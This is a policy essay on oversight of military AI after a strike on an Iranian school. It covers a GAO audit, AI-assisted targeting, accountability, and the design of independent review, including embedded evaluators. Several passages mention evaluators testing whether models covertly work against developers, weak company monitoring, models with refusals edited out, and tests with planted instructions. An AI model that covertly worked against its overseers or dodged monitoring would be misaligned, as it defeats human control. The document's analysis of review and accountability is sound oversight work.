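In August 2025 the department changed who supervises this work by having the chief digital and AI officer report to Michael instead of the deputy secretary. Michael has since set up the board that can waive testing rules. The January strategy then changed the meaning of "responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its own safeguards. GAO reads the strategy as clarifying that responsible AI uses models free from usage-policy constraints, so the term now covers removing suppliers' safeguards.

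President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying framework set stricter rules for agencies. The framework banned some uses outright, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. It allowed agencies to use AI to estimate civilian casualties or detect noncombatants before a strike only if they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw it. For other "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system under realistic conditions, train its operators and keep monitoring it. They also had to list those uses every year. An agency's chief AI officer could waive some of these duties.

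The framework appears to have stayed formally in force until Trump signed NSPM-11 in June 2026, so it was probably still in force during the bombing of Iran. The Pentagon has not said whether it applied the framework to the targeting software it used there.

Britain's Ministry of Defence put comparable duties into a single mandatory document, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It applies to AI throughout British defence, including systems that are not weapons, such as a model that ranks targets. Each major defence organisation must name a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams must assess and document ethical risks throughout a system's life, and the riskiest projects need approval from the top of the ministry. These rules are firmer than the Pentagon's tenets, but the ministry appoints the people who apply them, and there seems to be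 no public audit of how well they do it.

### The October 2026 audit

GAO has done such an audit of the American rules. It asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each, including tools that identify targets automatically, process surveillance data and help with tactical decisions.

| Question | Answers from ten officials |
|---|---|
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
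| Do the project's requirements align with the responsible-AI tenets? | Four said no |
| Will anyone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three didn't know |

Finding risks is part of the job, so the four offices that found none may deserve more attention than the six that did. The answers on requirements are more worrying, because engineers build and test a system against its written requirements. If the requirements do not mention monitoring or human oversight, a contractor can deliver what the Pentagon ordered without including either.

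The Pentagon had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet in all ten AI use cases the GAO reviewed, and had set up oversight bodies or begun to for nine of them, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

Ten projects are a very small sample. Officials counted 378 in February 2026 and thought the real number was higher. GAO didn't choose the ten at random, and it cautions that they can't show how common the problems are. Even in a random sample, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be compatible with anything from about 7% to 65% of all projects. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before Hegseth told the department in his strategy to move faster, so the situation may now be worse than the results suggest.

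The findings about staff and meetings do not depend on the sample. The Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department said that collaboration could have helped them with problems they faced during that gap. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished.

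GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and deal with the staffing needs of the division, where three people advise on hundreds of projects. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by October 22, NPR reported.

### Lawyers, civilian-harm staff and inspectors general

A US commander who plans a strike normally consults a military lawyer, who advises but does not decide. Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025 and said that he did not want military lawyers to act as roadblocks. Even a lawyer who does not fear dismissal depends on the target file. If the file describes a school as a naval building, the strike will hit a school even if the lawyer's advice on the law is correct.

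Part of the job of civilian-harm specialists is to question the file on a proposed target. The Pentagon expanded their work under a 2022 plan, a year after a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Under Hegseth, it cut these staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. The team at US Central Command, which ran the campaign in Iran, shrank from ten people to one. These staffing figures come from a Bloomberg investigation that cites unnamed officials, as reported by Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter article openly hostile to the administration.

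A full team could not have examined every target closely on the day either. Ten people dividing 1,000 targets over a 12-hour shift would have had about seven minutes for each, compared with 43 seconds for one person working alone. But a building that has stood for years does not need checking on the day, so ten people could have worked through the fixed sites in the weeks before the war, starting with the oldest entries.

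The Pentagon's inspector general has more formal independence than the lawyers or the civilian-harm staff, because the Senate confirms the appointment and the office reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. But Trump dismissed the inspector general in January 2025, along with those of many other agencies. The secretary can stop an audit that involves operational plans or intelligence if national security requires it, though Congress has to be told. The office found that the chief digital and AI officer was overdue in producing an AI policy and a plan to carry out the department's AI strategy, which left other officials unsure who was responsible for what.

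### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

The Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports, and lets staff plan a strike in one program. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven condenses hours or days of work into minutes. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and to help choose the weapons. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that the US carried out 13,500 strikes and that Maven supported almost all of them.

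Kane and Chaudhry write that the first day's pace, about 1,000 targets, was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They also cite the book *Project Maven* for a figure of 5,000 targets in a single day, or one every 17 seconds. Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London told MyJoyOnline that such speed leaves "very little time for meaningful verification of targets".

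The best military reason for speed is surprise, because commanders and missile launchers move once the bombing starts. But by July the head of Central Command had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The military could probably have delayed strikes on the doubtful fixed sites for a few days with little military disadvantage.

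Accounts of Claude's role differ. Kane and Chaudhry say it generated the first day's targets, but a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that Claude was used extensively in Iran but did not draw up target lists. The source has an obvious interest in saying so. Both accounts could be roughly true if other parts of Maven proposed the targets and Claude summarised or ranked the intelligence about them, but no public record shows whether that is what happened.

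### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab and a pharmacy beside it. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. As of June, the United States had not formally admitted causing the deaths, though it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby Revolutionary Guard base. US officials have told several news organisations that the missiles were American.

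The error in the data was years old. The school building had once been part of the base, but it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images later showed play areas and brightly painted walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency still had the building coded as a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, according to people who described the preliminary findings to The New York Times (2026).

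An analyst spotted the changes years before the strike and left a note that never reached the people choosing targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report. Bloomberg reports that the analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that senior officers had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that this directly contributed to the strike.

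No public source establishes that an AI model selected the school. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, citing New York Times reporting, says the military did not necessarily use Maven's Claude-powered functions for this attack. Semafor's sources blamed people and outdated data. Officials cited by Bloomberg listed overreliance on AI as a cause, alongside outdated intelligence and the cuts to civilian-harm staff, but they seem to have meant that Maven left less time for checking and that staff trusted it to catch errors. Erfan's headline says the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike, which is a stronger claim than those officials seem to have made.

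According to Amnesty International USA, Amodei said that the strike did not break Anthropic's limits, whether or not the military had used Claude, because "a human made that final call, not Claude". This follows because the limits cover autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, and a list of targets that a person approves is neither. Amodei could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so he presumably relied on other people's accounts of the strike.

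The statement also shows that the February dispute had little to do with this kind of harm. Anthropic's two limits were still in its contract on February 28. If Claude did process the file on Minab, its safety training gave it no obvious reason to refuse, because the file described a military building. A check on the age of the intelligence would have been the useful safeguard.

### From developer to commander

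If investigators found that a model had helped put a school on a target list, they would have to trace the error through the company that trained the model, the company that built it into a targeting system, the agency that supplied the data, the staff who used the system and the commander who approved the strike.

The developer knows the model's general weaknesses but, in Anthropic's case, nothing about how the military uses it after delivery. Holding the developer responsible is even harder if the military has modified the model, because the developer can argue that the edit caused the fault, and NSPM-11 doesn't require the government to disclose the edit. An armed force that edits a model's weights in effect becomes one of its developers, and should have to keep the test results it would otherwise demand from a supplier.

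Palantir, the integrator between the model and its users, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Yet some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. No one took responsibility because the users' assumptions about the software differed from what the company believed it had sold.

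After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that check for signs that a target is invalid and for errors that human reviewers missed. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes civilian protection as the company's new focus. The change suggests that such checks were feasible before the strike, though it doesn't prove that the old version was defective. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features, "so they don't get them". GAO's finding about requirements is consistent with his explanation.

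US law gives neither company much reason to fear a lawsuit. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a military contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Courts have also blocked many combat-related claims against contractors. The duty to warn could still matter for AI, because a developer that knew of a serious weakness and did not disclose it would have a poorer defence. A victim's family would need records to make that argument, and those records are usually classified.

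The operators probably knew least about the site. Semafor's reporting suggests that reviewers who saw only the outdated information had little reason to doubt it, unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. An investigation should make it a priority to establish whether they had time to do that. If they had a minute for each target, it makes little sense to hold them responsible for an error that an analyst found only by carefully comparing images.

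Commanders set the pace and decide which checks to skip. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows that US forces did not take all the feasible precautions the law of war requires. The Asser Institute goes further and argues that the failure was so apparent that it would be hard to deny that the strike's planners had at least consciously accepted the risk to civilians.

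That seems too strong on the public evidence. The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, and in a criminal case prosecutors have to show what particular people knew. In Minab, an analyst knew that the building had changed but presumably didn't know that anyone planned to bomb it, and the planners may not have known about the change. If CNN's sources are right about the warnings, the case is much stronger against the officers who bypassed them than against anyone of lower rank. The United States can be responsible under international law for an unlawful strike even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

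The difficulty of assigning responsibility for military harm predates AI. In October 2015 a US aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, after its crew and the forces on the ground misidentified the building. The military disciplined 16 people, brought no criminal charges, and concluded that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. If a language model contributes to a decision to attack, investigators cannot examine its part afterwards unless the system has stored the model's inputs and outputs.

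The records that investigators would need are fairly ordinary, and a military could specify most of them when it buys the system:

| Link | Records | What they would show |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, or whoever modified the model | Exact weights, filters and standing instructions in use; test results | Whether the fault was known, and whether an edit introduced it |
| Integrator | Written requirements; data passed to the model; its full output | Whether anyone asked for a check on the age of the data |
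| Data supplier | Source and last verification date of each target entry | Whether a correction existed and where it stopped |
| Operator | What the screen showed; time spent; changes made | Whether the human review was real |
| Commander | Warnings received; checks waived, with reasons | Who accepted the risk |

With the exact weights and the original input, investigators could rerun the case on both the modified and unmodified versions of the model. If only the modified version approved the school as a target, the edit probably contributed. They would have to repeat the test many times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently. They could not run the test without the weights, and a military that replaces its models within 30 days of each release could easily discard the version involved. Proposed laws would make some of these records compulsory.

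Someone also has to look at them. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody "checks the answer afterwards", since a military that doesn't assess the effects of its operations cannot tell whether its tools make things better or worse. Hudson complains that when an attack causes grave civilian harm, no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit or account publicly for what happened. A compulsory pause of the whole system would be hard to justify during a war, but the military could more easily suspend strikes on targets with equally old data until someone had checked them.

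The Pentagon opened its investigation of the Minab strike in March and interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The article also relays a CNN report that the military delayed a related intelligence review. By early July there was still no final account of what had happened, although the military had held evidence almost from the start, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings later that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would limit Hegseth's travel money until he releases them.

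Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been almost complete for months. In late November, nearly nine months after Minab, the military had still published nothing. After the Kunduz attack, it published a redacted version of its investigation in less than seven months.

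## What an independent reviewer needs

The Pentagon investigates its own strikes and decides when to publish the results, so nobody outside has been able to make it release the Minab findings. An outside reviewer might do better, but that depends largely on how independent they are. Independence has at least five parts: who appoints and can dismiss the reviewer, who pays, and what the reviewer may see, do and publish. Even a reviewer with a secure job and a generous budget is of little use if the military shows them only a summary of its tests.

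### The five parts of independence

The power to dismiss a reviewer matters more than the power to appoint one. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that Trump had broken the law by dismissing the Pentagon's inspector general without giving Congress the required notice and reasons. But the judge did not reinstate the inspector general, so the law did little to protect him.

Whoever sets a reviewer's budget can quietly undermine the review by leaving the reviewer in office with too few people to do the job. A private evaluator that depends on fees from the company it examines also has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) acknowledges this problem and says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially.

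A reviewer of a modified model needs both versions of the weights, a description of the edit, the filters and standing instructions, all the test results (including discarded runs), and the logs of real use, which may be classified. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss risks that arise earlier in development and risks in the procedures around the model, such as monitors that do not cover every use. Similarly, a military reviewer who saw only the edited model could not tell what the edit had changed, or whether officers were using the model for its approved purpose.

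A reviewer may have the power to advise, to delay or to forbid. Officials can ignore advice. A prohibition is binding, but a reviewer who can forbid a tool shares responsibility for what happens to soldiers who have to do without it. A reviewer with the power to delay can make the military answer objections, while the military still makes the decision.

A reviewer of classified systems can rarely publish everything, but can usually publish a conclusion and say whether secret evidence affected it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain these limits on publication "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI.

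### How existing bodies compare

The table scores seven public bodies and the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI let in during October and November 2026. A 2 means the body has what a reviewer of military AI would need, a 1 means it has part of that, and a 0 means it has little or none. Under "Power", a 2 means the body can forbid, a 1 means it can delay, and a 0 means it can only advise. The scores are rough judgements of each body's formal position in its own field. The table gives no totals because a good score in one column does not make up for a zero in another.

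| Body | Appointment and dismissal | Money | Access | Power | Publication | Could it review a modified military model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's operational test office | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes, if it oversees the programme |
| Government Accountability Office | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Pentagon's inspector general | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| US privacy oversight board | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Only for privacy in counterterrorism |
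| Dutch intelligence review board | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | No |
| British investigatory powers commissioner | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | No |
| British Defence Safety Authority | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Partly, for safety |
| METR at Anthropic | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Apparently not |
| Four evaluators at OpenAI | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Apparently not |

GAO has the most secure position of the American bodies. Its head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. GAO can sue for most agency records, though the president can shield some intelligence files. It publishes its unclassified reports for free. But it can only recommend changes, and the Pentagon often leaves its recommendations unimplemented for years.

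The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews US counterterrorism programmes, shows how quickly a well-designed body can stop working. The law limits how many of its five seats one party can hold. In January 2025 Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, leaving it with one member and no quorum.

The bodies that oversee Dutch and British intelligence can forbid operations. Before the Dutch intelligence services, including the military one, hack a target or intercept its communications, a minister must give permission and a three-member board, the TIB, must find that permission lawful. Parliament nominates the board's members, at least two of whom must have been judges. In Britain, a minister signs a warrant and a judicial commissioner must then approve it. The prime minister appoints the head of that system, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, on the recommendation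 of senior judges, and generally needs a vote of both houses of Parliament to remove the commissioner.

These two systems are good evidence that outsiders can review secret operations and refuse some of them. They are weaker evidence about AI oversight, because the judges assess a written request for one operation. A judge can decide in an afternoon whether a warrant is proportionate, but it takes longer to find out whether a model fails less than once in 1,000 uses.

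Britain's Defence Safety Authority belongs to the Ministry of Defence, and the defence secretary appoints its head, but it can order a unit to stop an unsafe activity and it publishes many of its accident inquiries. It deals mainly with accidents that endanger British personnel and the public, rather than with harm to civilians near a target.

No American body in the table has both a secure position and the power to stop anything, partly because of the Constitution. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot give executive powers to the head of GAO, because Congress can remove that person. A reviewer whom the president cannot dismiss may therefore be limited to giving advice. A reviewer with the power to delay a weapon probably has to be in the executive branch, where the president can usually dismiss its head.

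### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to advise the defence secretary, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) said the armed services had been failing to test weapons adequately and Congress was not getting the information it needed. The director, a Senate-confirmed civilian, approves the operational test plans for major weapons. The Pentagon cannot move a major weapon into full production until the director has reported on the tests to the secretary and Congress, but it can proceed even if the report is negative.

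On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to drop every function that the law did not require. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he argued that such functions got in the way of fielding the best systems quickly. Military Times (2025) reported that the order cut the office from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year.

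Hegseth also chose the acting director, Carroll Quade, who had been overseeing tests for the Navy, according to Breaking Defense (2025). His acting appointment avoided the Senate vote that is supposed to give the director some independence from the secretary. The order also ended the office's authority to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in its expertise, according to the watchdog group POGO.

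Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reports that some former officials thought the quality of the office's second opinions might fall but safety might not suffer. That is plausible for weapons the services already know how to test, but a good second opinion matters more for a language model with its refusals edited out, because nobody has much experience with such models.

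The office has since recovered some of its posts. GAO counted 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The cyber assessment team, probably the closest to this kind of work, has nine of its original ten. But the number of programmes the office oversees fell by about a third, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO attributed the drop to several factors, so the staff cuts do not explain all of it.

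A modified language model could easily be missing from the office's oversight list. The office has to oversee programmes above certain cost thresholds and those that the director or the secretary designates as major. Anthropic's 2025 agreement, worth up to $200 million, was well below the usual thresholds. GAO also asks whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programmes, and whether the office needs more secure workspace for them. Both questions apply to commercial models, which now run on the Pentagon's classified networks. The director can already designate a targeting model as a major programme, but might hesitate when the secretary has just halved the office.

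### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, and Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Amodei compared the arrangement to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Both companies also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

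Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now work at Anthropic, which cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace and can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

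OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

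Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published unusually detailed terms for its work with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks to assess how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. They take no payment, but OpenAI approves each of them and decides whether to grant requests for more access. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the complete report. Transluce says the pilot does not give it employee-level access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge.

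Rules about which sources a reviewer can use may matter as much as rules about redactions. According to terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that it declined. A reviewer at the Pentagon would need at least as much freedom, because the most useful information might come from a tester who mentions informally that the team skipped a test.

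METR's work on Anthropic shows how much difference unpublished evidence can make. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report in which it called the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR using the internal version of the report. METR did not yet have employee-like access, and Anthropic could still veto the review, though it made no redactions.

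Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this more to the models' limited capabilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The unpublished evidence therefore didn't change the conclusion that the risk was low, but it gave less reason to expect that conclusion to hold for later models. A risk kept low by limited capabilities may be less likely to stay low when a more capable model arrives than one kept low by safeguards.

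A second case came in November. Anthropic's public report had said that AI had sped up the company's research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the speed-up had exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Readers of the public version could not tell whether the speed-up was that close to two or much smaller, such as 1.2.

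After reading the private version, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR's wider assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore could not check much of the evidence for that assessment, though METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

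### Whether these evaluators may examine military versions

Neither company appears to have announced anything that would let an evaluator examine a military version of a model. OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. Transluce and Apollo Research do not mention ChatGPT Mil or Claude Gov in the terms they have described.

Even a broad agreement with Anthropic would not let METR read the Pentagon's prompts, because Anthropic cannot read them itself. METR might be able to examine how the company trains Claude Gov, but not what the Pentagon does to the weights after delivery. OpenAI runs its military models in its own cloud deployment and probably holds more useful records, but evaluators would need security clearances and the government's consent to see them. The Pentagon itself would therefore have to give a reviewer access.

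### Voluntary review before release

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that sets up a government review of the most advanced models. The National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", and their developers can voluntarily submit them before public release so that reviewers can find flaws while there is still time to fix them. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes this as independent review and links it partly to alarm over Claude Mythos, which is very good at finding weaknesses in computer code.

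The review is independent of the developer, but the NSA is part of the Pentagon and reportedly uses Mythos itself. Developers can also decline to take part. The review happens before a model's public release, so it would miss the changes a military makes afterwards, and a version the military builds for its own use may never be released publicly. The findings could still serve as a baseline if the NSA shared them with whoever later tests the edited version.

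### Objections to outside review

Officials are likely to object first that a report on how a targeting model fails could help an enemy fool it. But the Dutch and British reviewers already see secret operations, and GAO staff with clearances audit classified programmes. METR's experience suggests that a reviewer could publish its conclusion and whether secret evidence affected it, while keeping the details of successful attacks in a classified annex. The public would have to take a good deal on trust, but would still learn more than it does now.

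Delay is a more serious problem. Dutch intelligence services complained that prior approval was too slow and rigid for investigations of hostile hackers, and a temporary 2024 law moved some checks from before an operation to during and after it. In return, the body that supervises operations as they run gained the power to halt them. The Netherlands partly retreated from strict prior approval after six years, which counts against requiring it for every change to a military model. But the Dutch services can start an urgent operation before the approval board rules, and Britain gives its commissioners three working days to review an urgent warrant already in use.

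Expertise is scarce both inside and outside government. The Pentagon's responsible-AI division has three people, METR has six people at Anthropic, and companies can pay a good evaluator far more than a government office can. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face also says that access is of little use without expert evaluators and repeatable tests.

A small team can save effort by checking the military's tests instead of repeating them. Suppose the military runs 3,000 trials and the reviewer marks a random 300 of the answers again, which takes about 100 hours at 20 minutes each. If the military's markers got 30 of the 3,000 wrong, the chance that the sample contains at least one of those is about

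$$1-0.9^{30}\approx 0.96$$

or 96%. But if they wrongly passed only three answers, the chance falls to 27%, and three failures are enough to turn a pass into a fail. Random checks catch careless marking well and a few buried failures badly. The reviewer should therefore also write some difficult cases of their own and keep them secret.

Critics of METR already worry about capture, in which reviewers come to share the outlook of the people they review. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. It also acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good relations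 with the companies had shaped its process.

SE Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its criticisms of Anthropic's risk report. Those criticisms are evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly to be frank, but they do not affect the point about revocable authority. Military reviewers would face similar pressure to be lenient, since many people with the right clearances used to work for the armed forces or hope to work for their suppliers. Fixed terms, published conflicts of interest and a ban on working for a supplier for some years afterwards would help. OpenAI's protocols already include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

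The constitutional objection is that the president commands the armed forces, so no official should be able to withhold a weapon that the president wants to use. This objection is strong against a reviewer who could veto a tool in the middle of a war, but much weaker against a delay. The Constitution also empowers Congress to make rules for the armed forces, and Congress already holds back full production of major weapons until the test director reports. If a reviewer examines a model before it goes into service, and the president can personally overrule the reviewer, the president still commands operations.

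### A design for one decision

Suppose the US military has edited the refusals out of a model and wants to use it to recommend targets. Congress could give the review to the existing test office, which already has a power to delay, if it first fixed some weaknesses in the office. The director would serve a fixed term, with a budget and a minimum staff set in law. If the job fell vacant, a deputy from within the office would take over, so the secretary could not choose the replacement. The president could probably still dismiss the director, but would no longer gain a hand-picked successor by doing so. GAO would audit the office every year and publish the results.

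| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| Before day 1 | The military names the one job the model will do. Both sides agree on a pass mark, such as less than one protected site wrongly cleared in 1,000. The reviewer writes secret test cases. |
| 1 | The military hands over both versions of the model, the filters and instructions, and a description of the edit. The reviewer records a digital fingerprint of each file. |
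| 2–21 | The military runs 150 trials a day, or 3,000 in all. The reviewer marks 300 of the answers again, runs the secret cases, attacks both versions with planted instructions, and watches planners work with the model. |
| 22–24 | The reviewer drafts a finding. |
| 25–27 | The military corrects factual errors and asks for redactions. |
| 28 | The reviewer clears the model, clears it with conditions, or objects. |
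| 30 | The defence secretary decides. |

The 28-day review period starts only when the reviewer has everything on the list, because otherwise the military could use up the time by withholding files. Planners keep using the old model during the review. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the military may go ahead with the new model, and the reviewer has to explain the delay to Congress.

An objection would put the model on hold for up to 60 days while engineers repaired and resubmitted it. The president could lift the hold in writing at any time, but would have to send the reasons to the armed services committees within 48 hours. After 60 days, the secretary could deploy the model despite the objection by giving written reasons. The reviewer therefore couldn't block a model permanently, but a senior official would have to take responsibility for overriding the objection.

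The trials should use the database that planners will actually use, since the fault in Minab was in the data. A clearance would lapse after a year, or as soon as the fingerprint of the model in service no longer matched that of the model that was cleared. The reviewer would sample the logs once a month to check whether officers had begun to use the model for other jobs. The public would get a short notice listing the number of trials and failures, any conditions or overrides, and whether redactions had affected the finding.

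With ten days for the edit, this schedule would miss Hegseth's 30-day target unless the supplier gave early access. Without early access, the department would have to accept a 40-day wait for a model that helps choose bombing targets, compared with 30 days for one that writes presentation slides.

In an emergency, the secretary, and nobody lower, could put the model into use after 300 trials without a failure. A team could finish these in a day or two if the test cases were ready. The reviewer would get the files within 24 hours and give a first opinion within three working days, as in Britain. A second person would have to check every target near a possible protected site, and the system would have to keep complete logs. The permission would last 15 days, and the secretary could renew it once, to give the reviewer time to complete the full procedure.

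The emergency route is riskier because its test is shorter. Three hundred clean trials show only that the model fails less than about once in 100 uses, while 3,000 show that it fails less than about once in 1,000. If planners consider 1,000 targets a day and 2% of them are protected sites, the model will meet 300 such sites in 15 days. At the worst rate each test allows, it would wrongly clear an average of three sites after the short test and 0.3 after the full one. If planners caught 80% of those errors, an average of 0.6 sites would still get through after the short test and 0.06 after the full one. A commander facing a missile attack might reasonably accept the higher risk for two weeks, but without a fixed end date, the military could keep running it for the rest of the war.

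## Laws and international agreements

Only Congress could create a reviewer with the powers described above. Its members made many proposals on military AI in 2026, but none had become law by December 9. Most would regulate how the armed forces use AI and contain much less about which safety restrictions the armed forces may remove from a model.

### The Secure and Accountable Military AI Act

One of the more detailed proposals is the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), which the Democratic senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 2. It would require the defence secretary to designate certain uses of AI as "high-consequence": nuclear targeting and launch, support for lethal targeting decisions, cyber operations with effects outside the Pentagon's networks, autonomous weapons, and the analysis of people inside the United States. The secretary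 could add others.

The bill's coverage of support for lethal targeting matters most for language models, because it expressly includes intelligence fusion and target recommendation. Directive 3000.09 probably does not cover a model that checks targets for a planner, but the bill would.

The military could not put a high-consequence application into operational use until a senior official, no lower than an under secretary of defence or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had determined in writing that it met eight requirements:

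| Requirement | For a model that checks targets, this could mean |
|---|---|
| Realistic testing, with hostile conditions "where feasible" | Trials on the planners' own database, including planted instructions |
| Legal and policy review | Lawyers examine software that might otherwise never get a weapons review |
| Written record of missions, limitations, failure modes and assumptions | The file warns that the model assumes the target data are current |
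| Procedures to deactivate or override it | Planners know who can stop it, and when they must |
| Fallback procedures | Planners can return to checking by hand |
| Logs and retained records | Investigators can recover what the model received and answered |
| Continuous monitoring | Somebody keeps counting its mistakes |
| Training and doctrine | Planners know which errors to expect |

This list would address some of the gaps in monitoring that GAO found in October. But the official must ensure each item only "as appropriate to the application". The requirements do not specify a failure rate or oblige testers to compare an edited model with the original.

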